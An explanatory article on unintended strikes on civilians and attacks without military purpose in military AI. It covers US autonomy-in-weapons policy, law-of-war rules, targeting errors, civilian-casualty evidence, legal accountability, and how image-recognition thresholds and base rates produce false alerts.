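# Unintended strikes on civilians and attacks without military purpose in the use of military AI and automation

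## What counts as an unintended engagement or an attack without military purpose

Armed forces use software to find, identify and rank targets, and some of their weapons can attack without a further human decision. Errors in these systems can lead to strikes on people and objects that nobody meant to hit, and to attacks that bring the attacker no military benefit.

Suppose a drone films a road behind a front line. Image-recognition software labels a lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, an officer approves a strike, and a missile kills the driver. Another program, which searches radar images, labels a plywood and foil decoy as an air-defence battery. A second missile destroys the decoy. Nobody is hurt, and the real battery keeps working three kilometres away.

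This example is fictional. The strike on the lorry is an unintended engagement, a term officially defined in US policy. The missile fired at the decoy is an attack without military purpose, meaning one from which a commander who knew the facts would expect no military advantage. The second term has no official definition, so its meaning has to come from the law of war.

### The definitions in US policy

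The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an unintended engagement as force used against people or things that the commanders or operators had not meant to attack. This includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive replaced the department's first policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to November 2012.

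Civilian deaths therefore do not by themselves make an engagement unintended. If planners foresaw the deaths and the number stayed within those limits, the strike falls outside the definition. The 2023 edition reworded this entry, and Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the change among the revisions it considers problematic.

The directive also defines "failure", and does so broadly. A system fails when it loses some of its intended functions, when people perceive such a loss, or when it cannot perform as its designers intended. The causes named are:

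- human error and faulty interaction between people and machines;
- malfunctions, software coding errors and degraded communications;
- enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain;
- jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), decoys and other enemy countermeasures;
- situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated.

The list is open-ended, and nothing on it requires a malfunction. The software that mistook the lorry for a launcher, for example, may have been running normally.

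The Department defines "minimizing" failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly says this does not mean making risk as low as possible, which a force could do by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes a senior official responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it sets rules on review and testing.

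The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adopts the 2012 definition of failure and uses "accident" only for failures that cause unintended harm to people. By these definitions, the strikes on the lorry and the decoy were both failures, but only the lorry strike was an accident. A count of accidents alone would therefore leave out errors like the decoy strike.

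These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

### The legal rules and the idea of military purpose

The glossary of Directive 3000.09 has no entry for an attack that achieves nothing, and it mentions decoys only as a cause of failure. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers much of what the glossary omits.

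Danzin's teaching case *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, in the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites the rules on attacks in Articles 48, 52, 57 and 58 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) and the matching rules of customary law. Customary law also binds states that have not ratified the Protocol, including the United States.

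*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

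*Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective.

All three rules depend on the definition of a military objective. Under Article 52, an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army barracks normally meets both conditions, but it meets neither once the army has handed it over to a school, even if an old map still marks it as a barracks. An attack that offers no definite advantage on the actual facts also lacks justification under the principle of military necessity, which justifies force only so far as it helps to defeat the enemy.

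An attack without military purpose can still be lawful. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time of the decision, so a commander who takes reasonable care and still fires at a convincing decoy has broken no rule. An attack lacks military purpose, by contrast, if a commander who knew the true facts would not have expected an advantage from it.

Decoys complicate this test. A plywood battery contributes to the enemy's military action by drawing fire away from the real one. A commander who knows it is fake might still use a cheap shell to remove it, and that attack has a military purpose. Firing an expensive missile at it in the belief that it is real usually has no such purpose, and the enemy built the decoy to provoke that kind of attack.

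### Sorting cases by two questions

Two questions sort most cases. Did the commander mean to hit this target? Did hitting it bring a military advantage?

Whether an engagement was intended is best judged by what the commander believed the target to be. The officer in the example meant to hit the vehicle at that spot on the road, but she did not mean to hit a lorry full of pipes. If intention depended only on the target's location, almost no misidentification would count as unintended, and the official definition would lose most of its use.

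| Case | Meant to hit it? | Military advantage? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian mistaken for a fighter | No | No | Unintended engagement, also without military purpose |
| Friendly fire on own or allied forces | No | No | Unintended engagement, also without military purpose |
| A decoy mistaken for the real thing | No | No | Attack without military purpose; on a strict reading also an unintended engagement |
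| A false radar track, with nothing there | No | No | Attack without military purpose only |
| A real objective, with excessive collateral damage | Yes, but not the excess harm | Yes | Unintended engagement |
| An enemy tank other than the one chosen | No | Yes | Unintended engagement |
| An enemy depot, emptied weeks before | Yes | No | Attack without military purpose |
| A deliberate attack on civilians | Yes | None that the law recognises | Outside the subject |

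The terms "unintended engagement" and "attack without military purpose" overlap, and a strike on a misidentified civilian fits both. However, they emphasize different losses. The most important loss in a strike on a civilian is a life, whereas a strike on a decoy wastes a missile and the crew's time and may reveal the launch position. Friendly fire causes both kinds of loss, because the attacker kills people it wanted to protect and weakens its own force.

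Excessive collateral damage is hard to classify because the attacker hits the right target and gains some military advantage from it. Usually the attacker has misjudged who else is there. Software can contribute to this error, for instance by undercounting the people in a building. If the commander expected excessive harm and attacked anyway, the harm did not result from a mistaken estimate, and the attack was disproportionate under the law of war.

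The same reasoning excludes deliberate attacks on civilians from the subject. Someone who orders such an attack may hope to gain from terror, but civilians are not a lawful target and the law does not count that gain. Software might speed up the crime, but the attack would still be deliberate.

### The steps of targeting

Errors enter at different points between the first sensor reading and the explosion. The detailed US procedure is partly out of public view. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report of June 2026, states that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, and that the public can read only the edition of 2018. A simplified sequence has seven steps:

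1. **Find.** A sensor or an informant picks up something of interest, such as a long vehicle on a road.
2. **Identify.** Analysts or software decide what it is.
3. **Nominate.** Someone, or some program, proposes it as a target.
4. **Vet.** Staff check whether the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate and current.
5. **Approve.** A commander, often with legal advice, weighs the expected advantage against the expected civilian harm and authorises the attack.
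6. **Strike.** A crew or a weapon carries the attack out.
7. **Assess.** Analysts establish what the weapon hit and with what effect.

A mistake at the second step can still be found at the fourth or fifth. The seventh step comes too late to save the driver of the lorry, but it determines whether anyone learns of the error. If analysts rely on the same software to assess the strike, they may wrongly record the lorry as a destroyed rocket launcher.

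#### Decision-support systems

Decision-support systems work mainly in the first four steps, while people keep the decision to attack. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe these systems using the "OODA loop", a model of decision-making in four phases: observe, orient, decide and act. The software combines raw intelligence into a coherent picture in the observe and orient phases, then generates and ranks possible courses of action in the decide phase. Such systems date from the 1970s, when engineers wrote their rules by hand. Developers now train many of them on data.

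Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Image-recognition models detect and track vehicles and structures, language models search text for information about hostile actors, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. Much of this description comes from the company. Such a program can determine which objects come to a commander's attention, even though it does not fire weapons itself.

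Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so software that only proposes targets appears to fall outside it, even when the software's error kills the driver. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon might prove too narrow once software became closely involved in targeting advice and strike planning before launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it unclear how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. CSIS argues for treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

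#### Semi-autonomous weapon systems

Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows the weapon to perform other tasks automatically as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected, time the shot, and home in on the target in the final phase.

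The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile reliably attacks the target the operator selected only if that target, and nothing resembling it, is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. The directive relies on tactics and procedures to make this likely, but does not treat it as certain.

A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of tank. Just Security objects that the Department leaves unclear how tightly bounded a group must be. That is only partly fair, because the glossary explicitly excludes general classes of target, but the article's example shows a real gap. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The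 definition does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, so any vehicle the drones pick out is partly their own selection, and the candidates might include a tracked farm vehicle.

#### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised version lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service, in a text that Danzin reprints, describes the human as "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with supervised ones and "out of the loop" with fully autonomous ones.

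The definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and say the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share it. They note that it covers missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles that have existed for decades. It even covers landmines, though Directive 3000.09 exempts mines from its rules. A United Nations expert group has since agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

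Technical ability alone does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission on its own. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Used that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of procedure could make it an autonomous one.

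With an autonomous weapon, people vet and approve a kind of target, an area and a period of time before the weapon finds, identifies and strikes a particular object. No one checks that object between identification and attack, unless a supervisor notices an error in time. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine describes a future move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

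### Three sources of error

The lorry full of pipes could have come under attack for three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

An unintended strike can result from *wrong data* even when the software processes that data correctly. For example, a database may list a lorry's number plate as belonging to an enemy rocket unit that sold the lorry a year ago. Someone would have to correct the record to prevent a strike on the driver, since a better algorithm would rely on the same record. A record that was true when entered counts as wrong data once it is out of date, because the system treats it as current. Spoofed signals also count as wrong data.

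*Wrong inference from good data.* The camera may record the lorry perfectly, but the software may still classify the pipes as launch tubes. This is a false positive, a non-target that the system reports as a target. UNIDIR's examples of causes of failure include civilian objects that a system falsely identifies as targets. Most decoys also work this way. The radar image of the plywood battery is accurate, but the battery is mistaken for a real one.

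*Correct output wrongly used.* The software may report that a vehicle carries long tubes and could be a launcher, and flag it for an analyst to check again. If a hurried officer treats this as a confirmed launcher, the error is in how the output was used. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is poor interface design, such as a screen that shows "launcher" in large type and hides the uncertainty behind a menu. A unit may also use a list meant for further surveillance as a list of targets.

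Real cases often mix these sources. An old record can make an ambiguous image look convincing, and a short deadline can leave no time to question either. UNIDIR adds that after a complex system with many connected parts fails, it may still be unclear which part went wrong. To find out why the missile hit the lorry, investigators would need the original film, the database entry, the software's output and a record of what the officer saw on her screen.

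## Why armed forces want to avoid such strikes

An armed force has reasons to prevent both the strike on the lorry and the one on the decoy, even if its commanders care only about winning. One reason is how local people react when soldiers kill civilians, which researchers have measured fairly well. The other reasons rest more on single cases and on reasoning.

### The legal duty

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan or decide on an attack. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) points out that a commander who breaches them may face disciplinary or even criminal charges. The breach also makes the commander's state responsible under international law.

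A commander can obey the law of war and take every feasible precaution but still kill civilians by mistake. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, compared this problem with early self-driving cars. One study of the time found that these cars were five times more likely than conventional cars to be in a crash, yet were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad driving by humans. CNA concluded that designing weapons to follow the law of war is necessary but not sufficient, and that states should also work directly to reduce mistaken engagements.

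### Wasted weapons, friendly fire and lost trust

If a unit has 40 long-range missiles and fires 12 at decoy batteries, it has 28 left for real targets. It also loses surprise, because the crews of the real batteries now know a strike is under way and can move or hide. A mistaken strike on civilians uses up weapons and warns the enemy in the same way.

Friendly fire can account for a large share of a force's losses. CNA attributes 19 of 109 US casualties (17 per cent) in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war to friendly fire. The worst case happened at Nasiriyah on 23 March. A Marine company under heavy fire called for air support without knowing that a second company had already crossed a bridge to the north. The controllers told the pilots that no friendly forces were beyond the bridge, and the aircraft attacked the second company at least eight times in about 20 minutes, killing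 at least 10 Marines.

Errors also make operators distrust their equipment. If seven of the last ten "launcher" alerts turned out to be lorries, analysts will start to dismiss the alerts, including the correct ones. The force then gets little use from a system that can find real launchers. Distrust can spread beyond the operators. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, allied pilots had a reason to fear their own air defences.

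### Hostility among the local population

In a war against insurgents, soldiers depend on residents to tell them where fighters hide and where bombs are buried. When soldiers kill civilians, some residents may stop talking to them and others may help or join the insurgents, which leads to more attacks on the soldiers.

Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested whether civilian casualties lead to more attacks in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They used newly declassified military records to compare Afghan districts where violence had followed similar trends. Shapiro presented the results in Washington that August. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, he said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average-sized Afghan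 district over the next six weeks. In Helmand Province, he said, avoiding ten average-sized incidents meant six fewer attacks on US personnel and one fewer American casualty.

By that estimate, each such incident in Helmand led to an average of 0.6 further attacks and 0.1 American casualties. A revised version of the paper gives different ratios, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

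The working paper found no similar reaction in Iraq, but *Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2010) did, using records of the precise locations of violence from 2004 to early 2009. Insurgent violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in mixed and highly urban districts.

One likely reason is that killing civilians can reduce the information that other civilians provide. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* uses declassified data on tips that Iraqis gave to coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces inadvertently killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

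These findings are observational, so heavy fighting in a district could have caused both the civilian deaths and the later attacks. Statistical comparisons can reduce this problem but not remove it. The Iraqi results are still hard to explain by heavy fighting alone, because violence moved in opposite directions depending on who had killed the civilians.

The pattern may not hold in every war. Evidence from the Russian campaign in Chechnya, published by Jason Lyall in 2009, suggests the opposite. An army fighting another regular army also depends less on tips from residents. None of the studies cited here separates errors by software from errors by soldiers, although a bereaved family has little reason to be less angry if a program, rather than a soldier, misread the image.

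### Allies, voters and escalation

A host government can press for limits on the forces operating on its territory. President Hamid Karzai of Afghanistan first spoke publicly about civilian casualties in 2005, when he asked the NATO-led force there to reduce them. A set of rules for approving operations, known as the "Karzai 12", came into force that year at the request of Karzai and his government.

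Mistakes also strain relations with allies whose citizens are killed or nearly killed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two US aircraft attacked a British convoy near Basra, killing one soldier and wounding four. The pilots had seen orange panels that marked the vehicles as friendly, but their controller told them no friendly forces were near, and they decided the orange objects were rockets. Later in the war, US troops fired on a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and the people who had just rescued her. CNA says the incident drew further attention to shootings at roadblocks and from convoys.

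Allies may also come under pressure to stop supplying weapons. In 2017 the UK High Court ruled on whether British arms exports to Saudi Arabia were lawful, after campaigners objected to Saudi air strikes in Yemen. The effect of such strikes on voters is harder to trace, since support for a war also depends on its purpose, its cost and how well it is going.

A mistaken strike on another state can lead to escalation. That state's government cannot see what the attacker believed, so it may treat the error as a deliberate attack and retaliate. Pacholska lists three airliners shot down by surface-to-air missiles: an Iranian one in 1988, a Malaysian one over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian one over Iran in 2020. None of these incidents started a war between the states involved, but each led to a long dispute. The risk of escalation is probably greatest in a crisis, when leaders expect an attack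 and have little time to hear an explanation.

### The change of practice in Afghanistan

Some evidence from Afghanistan suggests that protecting civilians often does not make a force less effective. In those cases, commanders do not have to weigh all these reasons against a military loss.

CNA's analysis found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there resulted from misidentification, in which soldiers attacked civilians they took for fighters. Collateral damage from attacks on valid targets was about as common, though many people assume it is the usual cause.

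On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar Province watched a group of people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and the group was near a position from which the soldiers had been attacked before. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one person appeared to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people on the ridge were girls gathering grass for their animals. They carried sickles and had taken off their headscarves to wrap the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17.

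In Uruzgan Province in February 2010, analysts watching video from a Predator drone reported that there were children with a group of vehicles, but this information did not reach the US troops on the ground. The analysts had no direct line to the troops, and the drone's crew described the vehicles to them in more threatening terms and left out the children. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped only when the pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear.

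People made these errors without image-recognition software, so a human decision to fire does not guarantee a good outcome. For the same reason, CNA argues that states should compare how often autonomous weapons and other weapons hit the wrong target. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions the law requires.

The NATO-led force took several years to reduce the harm. High-profile incidents continued despite the "Karzai 12" and new directives in 2007 and 2008. In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, concluded that civilian casualties were undermining the whole mission. US officials also feared that residents would stop cooperating.

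Under McChrystal, planners looked for risks to civilians before an operation began and worked out alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or air strikes. Intelligence staff spent more time on "pattern of life" analysis, which establishes what people in an area normally do, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farm work for preparations to attack. CNA thinks these measures worked mainly because soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

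Civilian casualties caused by the force then decreased over time. The available data showed no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among the force's own troops, and in some contexts the mission went better. This is plausible, because if a check shows that a suspected launcher is a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, the force avoids a mistaken strike and keeps the missile for a real launcher.

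CNA's account gives no figure for the decrease, and it compares the years before and after the change, when troop numbers and enemy tactics were also changing. "No apparent cost" means that analysts found none in the data they had. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that every precaution weakens a force.

### Forces that accept the harm

These reasons do not restrain every force. An army that wants to drive civilians out of a region gains from their fear, and a government that controls its press and needs no allies has less to lose from civilian deaths. According to CNA, Iraqi forces in 2003 used human shields and placed military equipment at protected sites, so they knowingly endangered their own civilians. Other forces accept high civilian losses in order to act faster or protect their own soldiers. Israeli intelligence officers, for example, have described limits on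 how many civilians a strike on one militant in Gaza was allowed to kill.

The United States does not promise to avoid every such strike either. Its Directive 3000.09 aims for "acceptable levels" of risk, which implies a trade-off. If software needs stronger evidence before it labels a vehicle a launcher, fewer lorry drivers will die, but the force will miss more real launchers, which may then fire on its troops. The number of attacks matters too, because an error rate of 2 per cent produces one mistaken strike in 50 attacks and 20 in 1,000. A rate that seemed acceptable in a slow campaign could therefore cause many more deaths once software lets staff approve targets faster.

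A force's conduct is better evidence that it is responsible than its own statements, which prove little. It matters in particular how the force trains its people, investigates strikes, compensates victims and corrects the cause. The US military, for instance, gave every soldier going to Afghanistan a handbook on avoiding civilian casualties, based on real incidents. It also investigated its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz.

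States often pay victims without admitting legal responsibility, and Pacholska notes that they do so even after obvious violations. A payment therefore does not show whether the state thinks it broke the law.

Correction is the most demanding of the four. In mid-2005, US forces in Iraq changed their tactics at checkpoints and on convoys to protect civilians, but they did not apply these lessons in Afghanistan, where soldiers faced the same problems. The United States later applied lessons from Afghanistan in the campaign against Islamic State and in a 2016 national policy, but it has since cut much of its civilian protection staff.

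Developers and armed forces have to start correcting software before the first strike. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI launched by the Dutch government, calls on them to build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use.

### The objection to the word "unintended"

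A policy note for the same commission attacks the official term itself. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, argues that most or all "unintended engagements" by autonomous weapons are indiscriminate attacks, which the law of war already forbids. Article 51(4) of the first Additional Protocol describes three kinds:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
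- attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

Kgomosotho finds that misidentified targets, effects that spread beyond the target and technical malfunctions all fit this description. Because the ban has no exceptions, a policy of reducing such attacks to an acceptable level treats them as inevitable, although states have a duty to prevent them. The new term appears in no treaty, and in Kgomosotho's view it turns a prohibited act into a technical fault for engineers to manage.

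The objection is strongest where the harm is foreseeable. Suppose tests show that one in 50 of the vehicles a program labels as launchers is something else. A commander who approves 1,000 strikes on the program's advice, without further checks, can expect about 20 to hit the wrong vehicle, although she cannot know which. Calling those strikes "unintended" is accurate in that she did not mean to harm the drivers of those vehicles, but it leaves out that she knew roughly how many such mistakes to expect.

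The argument overstates the law. Friendly fire on soldiers is an unintended engagement but not an attack on civilians. The directive also counts disproportionate collateral damage as unacceptable, so it does not permit such attacks. Some level of failure has to be acceptable because no weapon has a failure rate of zero, and a ban on every weapon that might hit the wrong person would include soldiers' rifles.

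Kgomosotho argues that the defence of honest mistake cannot cover a machine's misclassification, because a machine cannot make a "mistake" in the legal sense. The law excuses a mistake if a reasonable commander, acting in good faith and taking all feasible precautions, could have made it. That standard depends on human judgement and on the ability to reassess a situation as it changes, and a machine has neither. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, because no person checks the individual object before the attack. With decision-support software, an officer still forms a belief about the target, and a court can ask whether that belief was reasonable.

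### When a mistaken strike is a war crime

A breach of the law of war is a war crime only if the person who committed it had a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree about what state of mind is required for attacks on civilians.

CNA writes that only intentional acts or serious negligence can be war crimes. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, describes a stricter standard. According to a 2008 decision by the International Criminal Court, war crimes in the conduct of hostilities currently require direct intent. By that standard, the officer who honestly mistook the lorry for a rocket launcher has committed no war crime, however careless she was.

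Recklessness, which lies between intent and negligence, means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its *Galić* judgment of 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians could be criminal. Under that wider view, the officer might be guilty if she knew that the software had mislabelled three farm lorries that week and still approved the strike without looking at the film.

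Bo's article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defended autonomous weapons in 2023. Heller argues that war already includes many accidents for which nobody is criminally responsible. A soldier may honestly mistake a vehicle for an enemy tank and attack it, or a normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians. In his view, a similar accident caused by an autonomous weapon would raise a special problem only if such weapons caused more deaths for which nobody is guilty than human soldiers do. Heller expects the weapons to identify targets more accurately than soldiers.

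Bo accepts that the gap in accountability exists but denies that it is inevitable. Lawmakers chose to concentrate on intended harm, and governments have often lacked the will to pursue other cases. The way staff divide targeting work adds to the problem. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how the analyst blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and nobody feels responsible for the deaths. Software adds more people to this chain, such as the workers who label training images and the engineers who test the model.

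Heller's comparison between human and machine accuracy is also hard to make. Armed forces publish few figures on how often their soldiers misidentify targets, and an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next battle. Most systems in use also combine humans and machines, so a software error can lead directly to an error by the officer.

Bo expects courts to move towards judging defendants by whether they knew of the risk, and to try more people for failing to supervise a system than for ordering an attack. Many cases would then depend on what the user could foresee and understand about the system. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system.

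The wider standard could also lead courts to blame the wrong person. In aviation, investigators and the public kept blaming pilots for accidents after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Similarly, a court that looked only at the last person to press a button might convict a junior officer for a fault that her superiors knew about but had not disclosed to her.

### When the state is responsible and no individual is guilty

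A state can be responsible for a strike even if nobody committed a crime. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its military commanders is always attributable to it. If an officer orders a strike on a lorry without checking film that she could have checked, she breaches the duty to take precautions. Her state is responsible for that breach even if she believed the lorry was a launcher.

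It is harder to say whether a mistaken attack on civilians is unlawful when the attacker made every feasible check. Some scholars think any attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction, whatever the attacker intended. They point out that the treaty mentions intent only where it defines the crime. Pacholska finds more support for the opposite view. In 2005 a claims commission set up by Eritrea and Ethiopia found that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but declined to hold Eritrea responsible without evidence of deliberate or indiscriminate attacks. The UK High Court took a similar view of the rule in a 2017 judgment on arms exports, as have the governments of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

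Pacholska illustrates the difference with an invented case. An automated system guards a military base near the front by looking for people who carry weapons, enter a set perimeter and ignore warnings. After dark, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base with machetes for protection, and the system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat and orders the system to fire once they do. Pacholska argues that neither the commander nor the state has broken the law if he could have done nothing more to check. In the other version, the system fires without separate confirmation. The state has then breached its obligations, because the commander used the system in a way that left out a feasible check.

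Applied to the lorry, the competing views give these results:

| What the officer knew and did | War crime by the officer? | State responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Made every feasible check and believed it was a launcher | No | Disputed; no, on Pacholska's view |
| Believed it was a launcher but skipped a feasible check | No, if the crime requires intent | Yes |
| Knew that the software often mislabelled lorries and approved the strike without checking | Disputed; yes, if recklessness is enough | Yes |
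| Knew it was a civilian lorry | Yes | Yes |

Faulty software is hard to classify under this scheme. Lawyers have traditionally held that harm from a technical failure, such as a missile's broken fin, does not breach the law of war. Pacholska warns against treating every military AI error this way, because a state could then blame the software for strikes that better testing would have prevented.

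### Error and policy

Intent still matters, even if the official term overemphasizes it. Two armies might each kill 20 lorry drivers in a month, one because its officers mistake the lorries for rocket launchers and the other because its officers have orders to stop all civilian traffic by killing drivers. Better images or a corrected database would save lives in the first case but not in the second, where only prosecution or outside pressure might help. Using one name for both would equate careless officers with murderers and make it harder to choose the remedy.

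The difference shrinks as such strikes are repeated. After the first dead driver, the army can truthfully say that it did not expect the software to confuse pipes with launch tubes. If investigators then find the cause and commanders keep using the same software with the same checks, the commanders have decided to accept the next death. An army that never investigates cannot plead ignorance for long either, because it could have found out what its weapons were hitting.

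## Image recognition that mistakes civilians for targets

The program that mistook irrigation pipes for launch tubes is an object detector, software that finds and labels things in an image. Armed forces run detectors on drone video and satellite images because they collect far more of both than analysts can review. Engineers can measure a detector's error rate in tests, but a commander cannot work out from that rate alone how many alerts will be wrong in a particular place, because the number also depends on how many civilian objects are in view.

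### From pixels to a labelled box

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as numbers for brightness and colour. The number of pixels an object covers limits what anyone can learn about it from the picture. At half a metre per pixel, a lorry 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 100 pixels, and any pipes on its back may show up as only a few pale streaks. At 10 centimetres per pixel, the same lorry covers 2,500 pixels.

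Most current detectors are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. People prepare the training images by drawing a box around each object and labelling it, for example as "lorry" or "launcher". The network predicts boxes and labels for these images, and a training program adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the human answers. Training requires many labelled images. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames, according to Defence Ministry figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir’s military AI*.

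After training, a typical detector processes a new image in four steps:

1. Early layers of the network respond to simple patterns, such as edges, corners and patches of even texture.
2. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or a long tube at an angle.
3. The network proposes many boxes that might contain an object and gives each box a score for every label it has learnt.
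4. The program merges boxes that overlap on the same object, discards those with low scores and displays the rest.

The network might score the lorry 0.72 for "launcher" and 0.21 for "lorry". The analyst then sees a box marked "launcher, 72%".

That number is a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that about 72 of every 100 boxes with this score contain launchers. Engineers can check calibration on images they kept out of training, but the result holds only for similar images. The detector also has a fixed list of labels, so if no training image showed a lorry loaded with pipes, it may give a high score to whichever listed object the lorry most resembles.

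### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the lowest score at which the program reports an object. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 a detector finds 90 per cent of the military objects in view and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce these figures to 70 and 1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.3 might increase them to 97 and 15 per cent. These figures are invented, but every detector has this kind of trade-off between missing military objects and wrongly flagging civilian ones. A sharper camera or better training can reduce both errors at once.

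The right threshold for alerts depends on how a unit uses them. It can be low if the unit uses alerts to decide where to point a second camera, but it needs to be much higher if the unit treats them as proposals for a strike.

Militaries can also use a detector to look for civilians. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests using object identification to watch the area around a target and send an alert if more people appear. A low detection threshold makes sense here because a false alarm causes some delay, while a missed person may die.

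### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose the detector, set at 0.5, searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It flags 90 of the military objects and 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 civilian ones. The analysts receive 585 alerts, of which only 90, about 15 per cent, are correct.

Nothing has malfunctioned. Civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than a high success rate among the military ones. Statisticians call the share of real targets among all objects the *base rate*. If the detector and its error rates stay the same, the results change with the number of civilian objects:

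| Military objects | Civilian objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 900 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
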